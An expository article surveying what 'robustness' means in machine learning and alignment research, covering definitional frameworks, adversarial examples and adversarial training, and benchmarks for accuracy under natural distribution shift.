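# The meanings of "robustness" in machine learning and AI alignment research

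## What a claim of robustness has to specify

In machine learning, robustness is the ability of a system to keep working properly when its inputs or surroundings change. Researchers also use the word in several different, stricter senses. Some mean, for example, that an attacker cannot fool an image classifier by altering a few pixels, and others that a medical model stays accurate when it moves to a new hospital. In AI alignment, which tries to get AI systems to pursue the goals people intend, researchers often mean that a system keeps the intended goal in situations unlike those of its training.

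No attacker can change the output of a chest X-ray classifier that labels every image "healthy". Tibo, Jaeger and Larsen (2021), in *A General Framework for Defining and Optimizing Robustness*, count such a constant classifier as maximally robust because they treat robustness and accuracy as separate properties. But if 95% of patients at the hospital where the developers tested it were healthy, its accuracy would fall from 95% there to 50% at a specialist clinic where half the patients are ill. Whether the classifier is robust therefore depends on whether robustness means stable answers or stable accuracy.

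Tibo and colleagues also showed how the stability of a classifier's answers relates to its accuracy. If a classifier has accuracy α on ordinary data, and a disturbance changes the correct answer with probability at most ε and the classifier's answer with probability δ, then accuracy on the disturbed data is at least α − ε − δ. For example, if the disturbance leaves the correct answers unchanged, a classifier that is right 95% of the time and changes its answer on 4% of disturbed inputs is still right on at least 91% of them. The move to the clinic does change the correct answers, so stable output gives no protection there.

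### Training, testing and two ways of scoring

In supervised learning, developers train a model on examples labeled with the correct answers, called the training data. A training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters, its internal numbers, to lower a loss, which grows as the model's answers get further from the correct ones. The developers then measure accuracy, the share of answers the model gets right, on examples they kept out of training. Schenk and Kern (2024) explain in *Connecting Algorithmic Fairness to Quality Dimensions in Machine Learning in Official Statistics* that a model's error on the training data systematically underestimates its error on new data, because the model can fit the noise in the examples it trained on. They add that the loss and the final measure can differ, for instance because one is easier to compute during training. In reinforcement learning, an agent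 has no correct answers to copy. It acts and receives a numerical reward, and training makes the actions that bring more reward more likely.

Accuracy on held-out examples predicts later accuracy well only when later inputs come from the same distribution as the training data. When they do not, researchers call the change a distribution shift and the new inputs out-of-distribution.

A tester also has to decide how to turn many results into one score. An average-case score is the success rate over typical inputs. A worst-case score counts, for each input, the most damaging change that the tester allows. The framework of Tibo and colleagues covers both, starting from the probability that a randomly disturbed input keeps its label. An image that keeps its label under 99 of 100 random nudges adds 0.99 to the average-case score and nothing to the worst-case score. The gap can be very wide for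 adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered on purpose, often slightly, so that a model gets them wrong. Such inputs may be rare among random nudges but still easy for an attacker to find. Adversarial accuracy is a worst-case measure, the share of inputs a model still gets right when an attacker may alter each one within a stated limit. Effective robustness, which is accuracy on shifted data beyond what the model's ordinary accuracy would predict, is based on averages.

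### Four slots

The most careful attempt to bring these uses under one definition is by Freiesleben and Grote (2023), in *Beyond generalization*, who noticed that the word does not even appear in the indexes of three standard machine-learning textbooks. They treat robustness as a relation with four parts. The robustness target is whatever should stay stable, such as accuracy after deployment, individual predictions, or the explanations that accompany them. The robustness modifier is whatever changes, such as the pixels of an image or the mix of patients. The domain is the range of changes that count, and the tolerance is how far the target may move before the claim fails. They would set the tolerance much lower for a model that supports clinical decisions than for one that detects emails from fraudulent academic publishers. In symbols, a target T is robust to a modifier M if

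$$d_T(T,\; T \mid do(M)=m) \le \alpha_T \quad \text{for all } m \in D_M$$

Here D_M is the domain and α_T the tolerance. The expression do(M) = m, which comes from the study of causation, means that someone sets the modifier to the value m, and d_T measures how far the target has then moved from its undisturbed state. Because the condition must hold for all changes in the domain, a single bad case defeats the claim, however unlikely it is. The definition measures only movement from the starting state, so a model that is bad everywhere could pass. For this reason, Freiesleben and Grote think the analysis is worth doing only for models that already perform well under training conditions.

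The field clearly needed such a definition. Tocchetti, Corti and colleagues (2022) summarised 380 papers in *A.I. Robustness* and concluded that the notion is ill-defined. Their own survey has this problem. The general definition they report concerns errors in a model's parameters, but the two main branches they describe, adversarial and natural robustness, concern altered inputs.

Freiesleben and Grote attribute the fragmentation partly to people wanting robustness for different purposes. A maker of self-driving cars worries about attacks, while an epidemiologist worries about forecasts that change the behaviour they are meant to predict. They reject the view that the word covers unrelated phenomena with no common structure, because their four-part definition fits the types they find in the literature, including attacks, natural shifts, shifts that a model's own predictions cause, and unstable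 explanations.

The remaining possibility is that robustness reduces to some better-defined concept, so that researchers could drop the word. They reject this as well, after going through the candidates:

- Extrapolation, prediction beyond the range of the training data, assumes that the relation between inputs and correct answers has stayed the same. Robustness does not. A dry cough was a better sign of Covid in 2020 than in 2022.
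- Ordinary generalization concerns new data from the old distribution, so it leaves change out altogether.
- Out-of-distribution generalization comes closer, but they object that nobody has fixed which distribution a model should generalize to, or how large a drop still counts as success. The term also covers only performance, and leaves out other targets such as explanations.
- Uncertainty quantification weights possible conditions by how likely they are, whereas a robustness claim gives every condition in the domain the same standing.

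The case against reduction seems sound. The case against a mere bundle establishes less than it seems to, since a shared template shows only that every use of the word can be written in the same form. It is no evidence that a method that helps when the slots are filled one way will help when they are filled another way. Freiesleben and Grote also draw their examples from supervised learning and do not discuss the objective a system pursues, which is the target that matters most to alignment researchers, though their definition does not exclude it.

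The template is also useful to lawyers and auditors. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025), a paper on assessing robustness under the European Union's AI Act, reduces it to "robustness of what" and "robustness to what", with thresholds that depend on the setting.

### An invented robot

All the numbers in this example are invented. A company trains a delivery robot in a town where every customer has a yellow parcel box beside the front door. In trials before launch, on routes held out of training, the robot takes 97 of 100 parcels to the customer's door. The company will accept a drop of up to 10 percentage points. It then runs four more trials of 100 trips each, recording two scores in the last.

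| Trial | Target | Modifier | Domain | Tolerance | Before and after | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary streets | Parcels left at the customer's door | Route | New routes, same town, dry weather | 10 points | 97, 96 | Robust |
| Doctored signs | Parcels left at the customer's door | Street signs | Any palm-sized sticker | 10 points | 97, 41 | Not robust |
| Snow | Parcels left at the customer's door | Weather | Up to 5 cm of snow | 10 points | 97, 88 | Robust |
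| New town | Parcels left at the customer's door | Position of the yellow boxes | A town where the boxes stand outside shops | 10 points | 97, 9 | Not robust |
| New town, second score | Trips that end at a yellow box without a collision | Position of the yellow boxes | A town where the boxes stand outside shops | 10 points | 98, 95 | Robust |

The verdict on snow holds only at this tolerance; a company that allowed a drop of 5 points would have to fail the robot. The 41 for doctored signs comes from testers who looked for the most damaging sticker on each route. The robot might well manage 95 with stickers of the same size in random places. That average fits the template if the modifier is the distribution that the stickers come from, instead of the individual sticker, but then it is a different claim. Even the 41 is only an upper bound on the true worst-case score, because a more skilful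 attacker might find worse stickers. Tibo and colleagues insist that robustness is a property of the classifier, and that the success rate of a particular attack is a tool for estimating it.

In the new town, the robot scores as well as ever on driving but poorly on reaching the right place. Alignment researchers later named these two kinds of stability capability robustness and objective robustness. The scores alone are not enough to determine what the robot was aiming at, since it might have misread the addresses and ended up at the boxes for some other reason.

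Suppose, finally, that pranksters doctor the signs on one trip in a hundred. Over all ordinary trips the robot still delivers about 95 parcels in 100, so someone who weights conditions by their likelihood would accept the claim of robustness. Under Freiesleben and Grote's definition, the claim fails if the domain includes doctored signs.

### The word before machine learning

Statisticians had this disagreement first. Stigler (2010) traces the statistical use of "robust" to a 1953 article by George Box, who met the problem while testing rubber and plastics for a chemical company. Box recalled in *This Week's Citation Classic* (1981) that the usual tests assumed normally distributed errors, but breaking strength, which depends on the weakest link, was unlikely to be normally distributed. He found that this affected tests comparing variances badly but tests comparing means very little, and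 he used "robust" for insensitivity to violated assumptions. Box (1979), in *Robustness in the Strategy of Scientific Model Building*, later limited the term to departures "of a kind which occur in practice" and argued that a robustness problem should include a probability for each departure. In 1964, Peter Huber had instead looked for the estimate that does best under the worst distribution in a neighbourhood of the normal one. Control engineers took up the word in the 1970s, when E. J. Davison used it for controllers that go on rejecting certain disturbances. Other control theorists of the period proved that a family of optimal controllers keeps a system stable even if the gain, the strength of the control signal, falls by half or rises without limit in every channel at once. In that result, stability is the target, gain is the modifier, and the theorem specifies the domain.

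### A limit on precise definitions

Most writers on robustness propose a definition and defend it. Hornischer (2025), in *Robustness and trustworthiness in AI*, examined what any definition could achieve and proved that four plausible demands on robust and trustworthy behaviour can be met together only in trivial cases.

His running example is a model that classifies images of handwritten digits. Suppose one trusts its answer "two" only if the answer is robust, meaning that the model also outputs "two" for every realistic image within some fixed distance. Suppose too that one can morph any realistic image into any other in steps shorter than that distance, with every image on the way still realistic. If one morphs a two into a seven this way, and the model's "two" is robust at every step, then the second image gets "two" because the first did, and so on until the seven gets "two" as well.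 An answer can therefore pass the test every time only if the model gives it for all realistic images or for none.

The main theorem needs neither the fixed distance nor the morphing. It uses four principles:

- Factivity: if the model shows a behaviour robustly, it shows that behaviour.
- Robustness: whenever the model shows a trustworthy behaviour, it shows it robustly.
- Countermodels: if a trustworthy behaviour is absent on some input, there is an input on which it is robustly absent. For "two", a clearly written seven or a black image should do.
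- Moore-closure: if a behaviour is trustworthy, so is the model's resistance to being tricked into it. On a given input the model resists if it either shows the behaviour already or robustly does not show it.

Suppose an image lies just outside the border of the twos, so that the model does not label it "two" but does label a very similar image "two". Resistance fails on this image. By Moore-closure, resistance is itself a trustworthy behaviour, so by Countermodels there must be an image where it fails robustly. The model would robustly withhold "two" on that image, but some very similar image would have to get "two" because resistance fails there. This is a contradiction, so the border image cannot exist. A trustworthy behaviour therefore has no decision boundary between images where the model shows it and images where it does not. The argument adapts Fitch's lemma, a result in the theory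 of knowledge that if every truth can be known, every truth is already known.

Hornischer then tests three definitions of robustness. If the safe distance is the same for every input, all four principles hold and the trivial result follows. He thinks this definition is too strong, though he grants that it is harmless when the classes are well separated. If each input only needs its own safe distance, however small, Countermodels fails and non-trivial robust behaviour becomes possible. But this definition is too weak. A typical neural network computes a continuous function, so a stop-sign detector that outputs "yes" above a confidence threshold is robust in this sense however it was trained. In *Robust Classification in ML*, Pichler and Tagliaferri (2026) build a logic on a similar idea, in which a classification is robust if it holds throughout some open neighbourhood of the input. Hornischer's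 objection seems to apply to this logic when the neighbourhoods are the ordinary ones on pixel values.

His third definition assigns probabilities to similar inputs, with more weight on the closer ones, and calls an answer robust if it stays the same on inputs that carry enough of the total weight, say 70%. He considers this the most promising of the three definitions, but not settled. With a fixed threshold below certainty, two statements can each be accepted separately while their conjunction has to be rejected.

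The theorem is about behaviour that must be robust on every input where it occurs. It does not show how often a given model fails or how far training can reduce the failures. The impossibility result does not apply to a claim like the one about the robot in snow, where the success rate is the target and the tolerance is 10 points, because that claim does not require a safe margin around every input. Hornischer lists a quantitative version, which would measure the width of the safe range or the probability of a stable answer, as an open question.

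## 2013 to 2019: accuracy under worst-case changes to the input

In the early 2010s, neural networks became the leading method for recognising objects in photographs. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found that a network could classify an image correctly but misclassify a barely altered copy, which researchers had assumed would not happen. For every image they tried, on every network they studied, they found a change to the pixel values that people could hardly see but that made the network give a wrong label of their choice. For example, they made AlexNet, a well-known image classifier of the time, label a series of different photographs "ostrich". They called the altered images adversarial examples.

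Random changes reduced accuracy far less than adversarial ones. A network still classified 51% of handwritten digits correctly with so much random noise added that people could hardly read them. Adversarial changes about a sixteenth as large reduced its accuracy to zero. In *Optimism in the Face of Adversity*, Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues (2020) explain that the difference arises because the boundary where a network's answer changes is far from an image in most random directions but very close in a few.

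Szegedy and colleagues used the word "robust" in two ways. They expected a good network to be "robust to small perturbations of its input", since a tiny change cannot turn one object into another. In the same introduction they called the adversarial examples themselves "relatively robust", because images made to fool one network often fooled others, including networks trained on different data. Among their digit classifiers, the share of these images that also fooled a second classifier ranged from 2% to 87%. Later researchers kept the first use and called the second property transferability.

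Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, rejected the early guesses that networks are vulnerable because they are too irregular or fit their training data too closely. They pointed out that even a linear classifier, which multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results, has the problem. If an attacker may change each of n pixels by at most ε, and the weights have average size m, the attacker can move the total by εmn. With ε = 0.01 and m = 0.5, that is 0.5 for an image of 100 pixels and 500 for an image of 100,000, although no pixel changes by more than 0.01 in either case. Engineers design neural networks to behave almost linearly because this makes them easier to train, and Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that the networks have the same weakness as a result.

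They also tried adding adversarial examples to the training data, which cut a network's error rate on adversarial digits from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on randomly disturbed digits barely helped, leaving the error rate on adversarial digits between 86% and 90%. Adversarial training also slightly improved accuracy on ordinary digits, so at this stage robustness seemed to come without any loss of ordinary accuracy. But they had made their adversarial examples with one quick method, and a network can learn to resist one method and still fail against a better one.

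### The min-max formula

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, first defined what a robust classifier should achieve and then asked how to train one. Their definition starts from W, the worst loss that an attacker can cause on one image:

$$W(\theta, x, y) = \max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)$$

Here x is an image, y its correct label, θ the network's parameters and L the loss. The symbol δ stands for a change that the attacker adds to the image, and S is the set of changes the attacker may use. The maximum picks the change in S that makes the loss as large as possible. Training should then find

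$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\,W(\theta, x, y)\,\big]$$

The symbol E averages the worst loss over images and labels from the data distribution D, and the developers look for the parameters θ that minimise this average. The name min-max refers to this minimum over a maximum. In the main experiments, S contained every change that moved no pixel value by more than ε. For colour images, whose values run from 0 to 255, ε was 8.

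In Freiesleben and Grote's terms, the pixels are the modifier and S is the domain. The formula takes the worst case over changes but only the average over images. A network can therefore score well even if an attacker succeeds on every picture of a rare kind.

Adversarial training is a practical way to approach this minimum:

1. The algorithm takes a batch of training images with their correct labels.
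2. For each image, it starts at a random point within the limit and makes a few small steps (seven in the colour-image experiments), each in the direction that raises the network's loss. If a step goes past the limit, the algorithm brings the image back inside.
3. It computes the loss on the altered images, still with the original labels, and adjusts θ to lower that loss.
4. It takes the next batch and searches again from scratch, because the adjusted network has different weak points.

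The search in step 2 only approximates the true maximum, and if it missed much worse changes, the model would be less robust than it appeared. To check, Mądry and colleagues restarted the search from 100,000 random points around each of several images, and it ended at nearly the same loss every time. They conjectured that no attacker who relies on the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest, would do much better. The experiments support this conjecture but don't prove it, and the researchers acknowledge that isolated worse points could exist.

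They tested the method on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. With normal training, their large network correctly classified 95.2% of unaltered test images. With adversarial training, it correctly classified 87.3% of unaltered images and 45.8% of images altered by the strongest attack they tried. The same network scored 56.1% against a quick one-step attack, so adversarial accuracy is hard to interpret without knowing which attack was used. On handwritten digits, an easier task with a different limit on changes to the image, the method reached 98.8% on unaltered images and 89.3% under the strongest attack.

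Network size mattered a great deal. Some small networks trained against strong attacks became constant classifiers, like the one in the hospital example, and gave every image the same label. Normal training would have made these networks accurate.

### The price in ordinary accuracy

The fall from 95.2% to 87.3% on unaltered images turned out to be typical. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018), Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues trained a narrower network on CIFAR-10 with several limits on the attacker.

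| Largest change to any colour value (out of 255) | Normal training: unaltered images | Normal training: adversarial accuracy | Adversarial training: unaltered images | Adversarial training: adversarial accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 92.20% | 0.99% | 89.64% | 69.92% |
| 4 | 92.20% | 0.08% | 86.54% | 57.79% |
| 8 | 92.20% | 0.00% | 79.57% | 41.93% |

At the limit of 8, training on a half-and-half mixture of unaltered and adversarially altered images raised ordinary accuracy to 84.72% but lowered adversarial accuracy to 37.56%.

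To show that better training methods might never remove the trade-off, they constructed an artificial problem with two classes. One feature of each input agrees with the correct answer 95% of the time, and the attacker cannot change it enough to matter. There are also a great many weak features. Each is nearly useless by itself, but their average gives the right answer more than 99% of the time. A small shift to every weak feature is enough to make the average point to the wrong class. A classifier can get well above 95% only by relying on the weak features, and then it is open to attack. They proved that if the strong feature is right with probability p, and a classifier makes errors on a share e of ordinary inputs, then its adversarial accuracy is at most

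$$\frac{p}{1-p}\, e$$

For p = 0.95, adversarial accuracy is at most 19 times the ordinary error rate e, so a classifier with 99% ordinary accuracy has at most 19% adversarial accuracy. More data would not raise this limit, because the conflict between ordinary and adversarial accuracy comes from the data distribution.

The theorem may not apply to photographs. It assumes that no classifier can be both robust and very accurate, which is false for some problems. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training on small sets of handwritten digits improved ordinary accuracy. But even if a robust and very accurate classifier exists, normal training may not find it.

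*Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) splits the error under attack into the ordinary error and a boundary error, which comes from inputs that the classifier gets right but that a permitted change can push across a decision boundary. For Mądry's CIFAR-10 network, the ordinary error is 12.7% and the boundary error about 41.5%. The paper's training method lets developers choose how to balance the two errors, and it won a 2018 competition with about 2,000 submissions.

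### Training on images with the wrong labels

The artificial problem suggested that networks might be vulnerable because they use weak but real signals. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, tested this on photographs. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, such as how furry the image looks. For two classes, with y equal to +1 or −1, a feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label, and robustly useful if it still does so after the attacker's best change:

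$$\mathbb{E}[\,y \cdot f(x)\,] \ge \rho > 0 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}}\, y\cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma > 0$$

Here "inf" means the lowest value the attacker can force. A non-robust feature is useful but fails the second condition. It predicts the label on ordinary images, but an attacker can reverse it.

The main experiment used training images that looked mislabelled to people. For example, Ilyas and colleagues took a photograph of a dog, picked another class, "cat", made a tiny change that caused a normally trained network to answer "cat", and gave the picture that label. They did this for the whole training set, trained a new network on it in the normal way, and tested that network on unaltered photographs with the correct labels.

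The new network classified 63.3% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly, compared with 95.3% for a normally trained network and 10% for guessing. On a set of larger photographs in a few broad classes, it scored 87.9%, compared with 96.6% for normal training. Because the training labels had been chosen at random, they had almost no relation to what people see in the pictures, so the network must have learned mostly from the tiny changes.

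Gabriel Goh objected that a little information from visible features could have leaked into the training set. A second version of the experiment answers this objection well. It gave all images of a class the same wrong label, so that every dog was labeled a cat, for example. A network that learned from visible features would then misclassify real dogs, so any leak would lower its score. The network still scored 43.7% on CIFAR-10 and 64.4% on the larger photographs.

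Another objection came from Preetum Nakkiran, who constructed adversarial examples that carry no useful information, so a network trained on them learns nothing that helps on real images. Ilyas and colleagues accept this and say only that non-robust features are one source of vulnerability. Their title is therefore stronger than their claim, because their experiment shows only that some adversarial examples are features, and Nakkiran's examples are bugs.

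### A failure of capability or of objective?

Under attack, the accuracy of a normally trained network falls from 92% to zero. The network had learned patterns that do predict the labels of new photographs, and the attacker fooled it by altering those patterns. On this description, the drop is not simply a loss of capability, because the network did well at a slightly different task from the one people intended, rather like the hypothetical delivery robot in the new town.

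An image classifier only turns pixels into a label, so it is doubtful that it has an objective. Its answers still follow a rule, and the relabelling experiment identifies part of it. The experiment also suggests where the mismatch arose. The developers wanted a classifier that relied on what people see, but, as Ilyas and colleagues note, the training loss rewards any feature that predicts the label and gives no special weight to ears and tails. If this is a wrong objective, it was already in the loss. Nakkiran's examples are better described as lost capability, because there the network responds to something that predicts nothing. Adversarial accuracy falls in both cases, so that score does not distinguish them.

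People may also disagree about whether there was any mistake. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), a philosophical treatment of the result, raises the possibility that people miss non-robust features only because human eyesight is too coarse. On that view, whether a classifier should use them depends on what it is for. Non-robust features seem to fall under both adversarial examples and specification, the problem of telling a system what one wants. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, published separate briefs on these two topics in its series on key concepts in AI safety.

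Ilyas and colleagues attribute adversarial vulnerability to "misalignment", by which they mean a mismatch between the distance measure that limits the attacker and the one implicit in the data, rather than anything about goals.

### The threat-model objection

A threat model describes what an attacker wants, knows and can do. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, found that well over fifty papers on defences used the same threat model, in which the attacker receives a random image and may change it only within a small numerical limit. Many of these papers were motivated by security, so Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product that someone would attack in this way. They could not find a convincing case where the change had to be undetectable. For example, people who stream a boxing match illegally can crop the picture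 because their viewers will put up with it, spammers write their messages from scratch, and someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over.

They also doubted that the numerical limit matches what people notice. Moving an image sideways by one pixel is hard to see but counts as a large change, and images that are equally far from the original by the usual measure can look very different. Gilmer and colleagues attacked the best defence for handwritten digits at the time, Mądry's, with changes that were not bound by the limit but kept every digit legible, and its accuracy fell to 0%.

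Their last complaint was that adversarial training can increase errors on unaltered images, which an attacker can exploit by submitting such images until the system gets one wrong. Mądry's CIFAR-10 network misclassifies 12.7% of unaltered images after adversarial training and 4.8% after normal training, so each attempt is more than twice as likely to succeed against the defended network.

Ian Goodfellow, a co-author of the paper, disagreed with this last point in a separate subsection. He argued that an attacker cares less about the number of errors than about whether they are easy to find, repeatable and common to many models. He proposed that developers estimate how often they will face an attacker and choose accordingly. In a comparison of three networks, one defended network was better than the undefended one only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time. He also defended the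 study of small changes as basic research that might help security later.

Others argued that the research does not need a realistic attacker. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) lists security as only one of three reasons for it, along with estimating how badly a system can fail and measuring progress in machine learning. The security researcher Nicholas Carlini made the same case to alignment researchers in *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, a talk from about 2024. His example was a picture of a cat that a network confidently labelled "guacamole" after a tiny change. He conceded that nobody will ever profit from causing this mistake, but argued that if a determined adversary cannot make a system fail, it will not fail by chance either.

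This answers the complaint about motives but not the one about limits, because Carlini's inference holds only for the changes that the adversary was allowed to make. A network that withstands pixel changes of 8 in 255 may still fail on images taken in fog or with a new camera, and whether adversarial training helps there is a separate empirical question. Goodfellow and his co-authors originally meant the numerical limit as a toy problem and hoped that its solution would carry over to other problems. In 2018, Gilmer and colleagues judged that the best solutions did not seem to carry over.

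### Broken defences and the current state

Robustness has also been hard to measure within the standard rules. Finding the most damaging change exactly is computationally intractable in general, so reported scores are only upper bounds on robustness. Gilmer and colleagues counted 18 published defences that later tests showed to be weaker than claimed. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) describes successful attacks on seven defences. Often a defence had only made the gradient useless to the usual search, without removing the adversarial examples. The paper also states that slowing an attack from one second to ten does not increase robustness.

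Gilmer and colleagues recommended watching for results that make no sense, such as a defence that does better against a stronger attacker. Carlini demonstrated a similar case in his talk. A defence from a leading security conference had 92% accuracy on unaltered images and higher accuracy under its authors' own attack, so the attack was clearly not working. When he changed one character in the code, accuracy fell to about 5%.

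He found this alarming because image classifiers should be the easiest case. The goal is simple to write down, and the gradient methods that train a network can also search for its errors automatically. He said that after more than 9,000 papers in about ten years, researchers still could not evaluate defences reliably. The record for adversarial accuracy on CIFAR-10 had also levelled off, though in 2020 it had been rising steadily enough to project about 90% by the time of his talk. He suggested that one reason might be that the problem is too hard as posed, since it gives the attacker full access to the network and control of every pixel.

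His curve stops around 2024, so it does not give the best score for 2025 or 2026. The underlying weakness was still an open research problem in February 2026, when *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* appeared. The paper examines how common the weakness is among convolutional networks, a standard design for image recognition, not how well the best defended network scores.

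Carlini advised his listeners to choose alignment problems that do not require solving the adversarial-example problem first, because otherwise they were "going to lose".

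## 2018 to 2021: accuracy on data unlike the training data

Classifiers can fail without any attacker, for example because of fog, a cheaper camera or a new hospital. By 2019, several groups of machine-learning researchers were using "robustness" to mean accuracy under such changes. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, observed that many papers treated "robustness" and "adversarial robustness" as the same thing. In speech recognition, where noise is everywhere, researchers cared more about street noise and background chatter than about maliciously altered recordings.

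Hendrycks and Dietterich wrote the two meanings side by side. For a classifier f, they are

$$\text{corruption: } \mathbb{E}_{c\sim C}\big[\mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal D}(f(c(x))=y)\big] \qquad \text{adversarial: } \min_{\|\delta\|_p<b}\mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal D}(f(x+\delta)=y)$$

Here P is the share of images that the classifier gets right, c is a corruption such as blur, and C is the mix of corruptions that occurs in the world. Corruption robustness is the average accuracy over this mix, while adversarial robustness is the accuracy under the worst change δ within the limit b. In the adversarial formula as written, the attacker must use the same δ on every image, whereas Mądry's stronger attacker could choose a new δ for each one.

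### Corrupted photographs

Hendrycks and Dietterich built their benchmark, ImageNet-C, from the validation photographs of ImageNet, a 1,000-class collection that was then the main test of image recognition. They applied 15 kinds of corruption to the photographs, such as blur, snow, fog, sensor noise and JPEG compression, at five strengths each. They asked developers not to train on these corruptions, because the benchmark is meant to test how well a network handles corruptions absent from its training data. Earlier studies had found that training on one kind of blur does not prepare a network for other kinds.

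For each corruption, the score is the sum of a network's error rates at the five strengths, divided by AlexNet's sum. The average over the 15 corruptions, written as a percentage, is the mean corruption error, so AlexNet gets 100 and lower is better. ResNet-50, a standard design from 2015, got 76.7, but it also makes fewer errors than AlexNet on clean photographs (23.9% compared with 43.5%). Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore computed a second score from the rise in errors above each network's clean error rate. ResNet-50 got 105.0 on this score, slightly worse than AlexNet. The researchers concluded that corruption robustness in itself had barely changed between the two designs. Some newer designs did better on both scores, such as ResNeXt-50, which got 68.2 and 88.6.

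Their companion benchmark, ImageNet-P, tests a network on sequences of more than 30 frames in which an image changes gradually, and counts how often the network's prediction changes. ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, changed its prediction between neighbouring frames 15.6% of the time when the image gradually changed scale. Robustness here means that the prediction stays the same, so a network that gives the same wrong answer on every frame gets a perfect score.

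Tests on ImageNet-P also gave early evidence that robustness to attacks might carry over to other kinds of image change. Other researchers had already broken a defence called adversarial logit pairing, yet a network fine-tuned with it changed its answers 41% less often on a version of the benchmark with small images. This was only one network, but the benefit extended to noise, blur and weather, which the defence was not designed for.

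A good score on ImageNet-C does not guarantee robustness to changes that the benchmark leaves out. *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* (2019) notes that ImageNet-C contains no occlusions, translations or rotations. The benchmark's images are also artificial, since a program adds the fog to photographs taken in clear weather.

### A rebuilt test set

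In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, following the original procedures as closely as they could and using new images from the same sources. For ImageNet, they collected Flickr photographs uploaded in a similar period to the originals and paid online workers to pick out the ones that showed the right object. They then tested a decade's worth of published classifiers on 2,000 new CIFAR-10 images and 10,000 new ImageNet images.

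Every classifier was less accurate on the new test sets, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet. The best ImageNet model dropped from 82.9% to 72.2%, and AlexNet from 56.5% to 44.0%. The ranking of the models hardly changed, and each point gained on the old test set came with about 1.1 points on the new one for ImageNet and 1.7 for CIFAR-10. This is evidence against the explanation that researchers had tuned their models to the old test sets over years of reuse, since newer models would then have gained less on the new images than on the old ones.

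Recht and colleagues therefore attributed the drop to slightly harder images. To check, they built three versions of the new ImageNet set, all correctly labelled, which differed in how many of the workers had to agree that a photograph showed the object. On the version closest to the original test set in worker agreement, average accuracy was 11.8 points lower than on the original. It was 3.2 points lower on a stricter version and 2.1 points higher on the strictest.

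Even the main result depends on how one matches the two sets. *The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues, 2020) cites a later analysis by a group including Ilyas, Tsipras and Mądry. That analysis found a statistical bias in the matching and estimated a drop of only 3.6% after correcting for it. The size of a "natural" shift thus depends partly on how it is measured. The stable ranking, which led to a new definition of robustness, does not depend on that correction.

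### Effective robustness

If accuracy on the new data is almost entirely predictable from accuracy on the old, a better score on the new data may show only that a network is better in general. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, proposed to subtract the prediction. The effective robustness of a model f is

$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_2(f) - \beta(\mathrm{acc}_1(f))$$

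where acc₁ is accuracy on the ordinary test set, acc₂ is accuracy on the shifted one, and β gives the shifted accuracy that one would expect from a normally trained model with that ordinary accuracy. They paired it with relative robustness, the change in shifted accuracy that a method brings when one applies it to a given model. Without this check, a method could earn high effective robustness by making a model worse everywhere, as long as it made the model less bad on shifted data than expected.

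The networks in the following example are invented, but the prediction uses the line Recht and colleagues fitted to their ImageNet results, new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2.

| Network | Old test set | New test set | Predicted for new set | Effective robustness | Relative robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 76.0% | 64.2% | 64.2% | 0 | n/a |
| Larger network | 80.0% | 68.6% | 68.6% | 0 | +4.4 |
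| Method A | 74.0% | 65.2% | 61.9% | +3.3 | +1.0 |
| Method B | 64.0% | 56.0% | 50.8% | +5.2 | −8.2 |

The larger network is the best choice on the new data, although its effective robustness is zero. Method B is the worst choice, although its effective robustness is the highest. Only method A improves both accuracy on the new data and effective robustness. Taori and colleagues rescaled the accuracies before making their own predictions so that the line could not go above 100%.

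### What adversarial training gained on natural shifts

Taori and colleagues evaluated 204 ImageNet models under 213 test conditions. Their natural shifts used only unmodified images, including the rebuilt ImageNet set, photographs of objects in varied scenes, and short video clips. For the clips, they scored each model on the worst frame among about 20 neighbouring frames that people can hardly tell apart. Because this measures worst-case accuracy, though without an attacker, adversarial training might be expected to help.

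By the main measure, effective robustness, the adversarially trained models averaged gains of 6.7 points on one set of clips and 4.9 on the other. But their average relative robustness, measured on ResNet-50 models, was −8.5 and −0.7 points. Like method B, they started with low accuracy and lost less of it than expected. Normally trained networks still classified more of the worst frames correctly on the first set of clips.

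On the rebuilt ImageNet set, effective robustness had almost no correlation with robustness to pixel attacks (−0.05) and only a weak one with average accuracy on artificial corruptions (0.24). Recht and colleagues had already tested a standard adversarially trained network on their new CIFAR-10 images and found it almost exactly on the line. Adversarial training had lowered the ordinary accuracy of Mądry's network from 95.2% to 87.3%, and on their line that drop corresponds to a fall from about 88% to about 75% on the new images.

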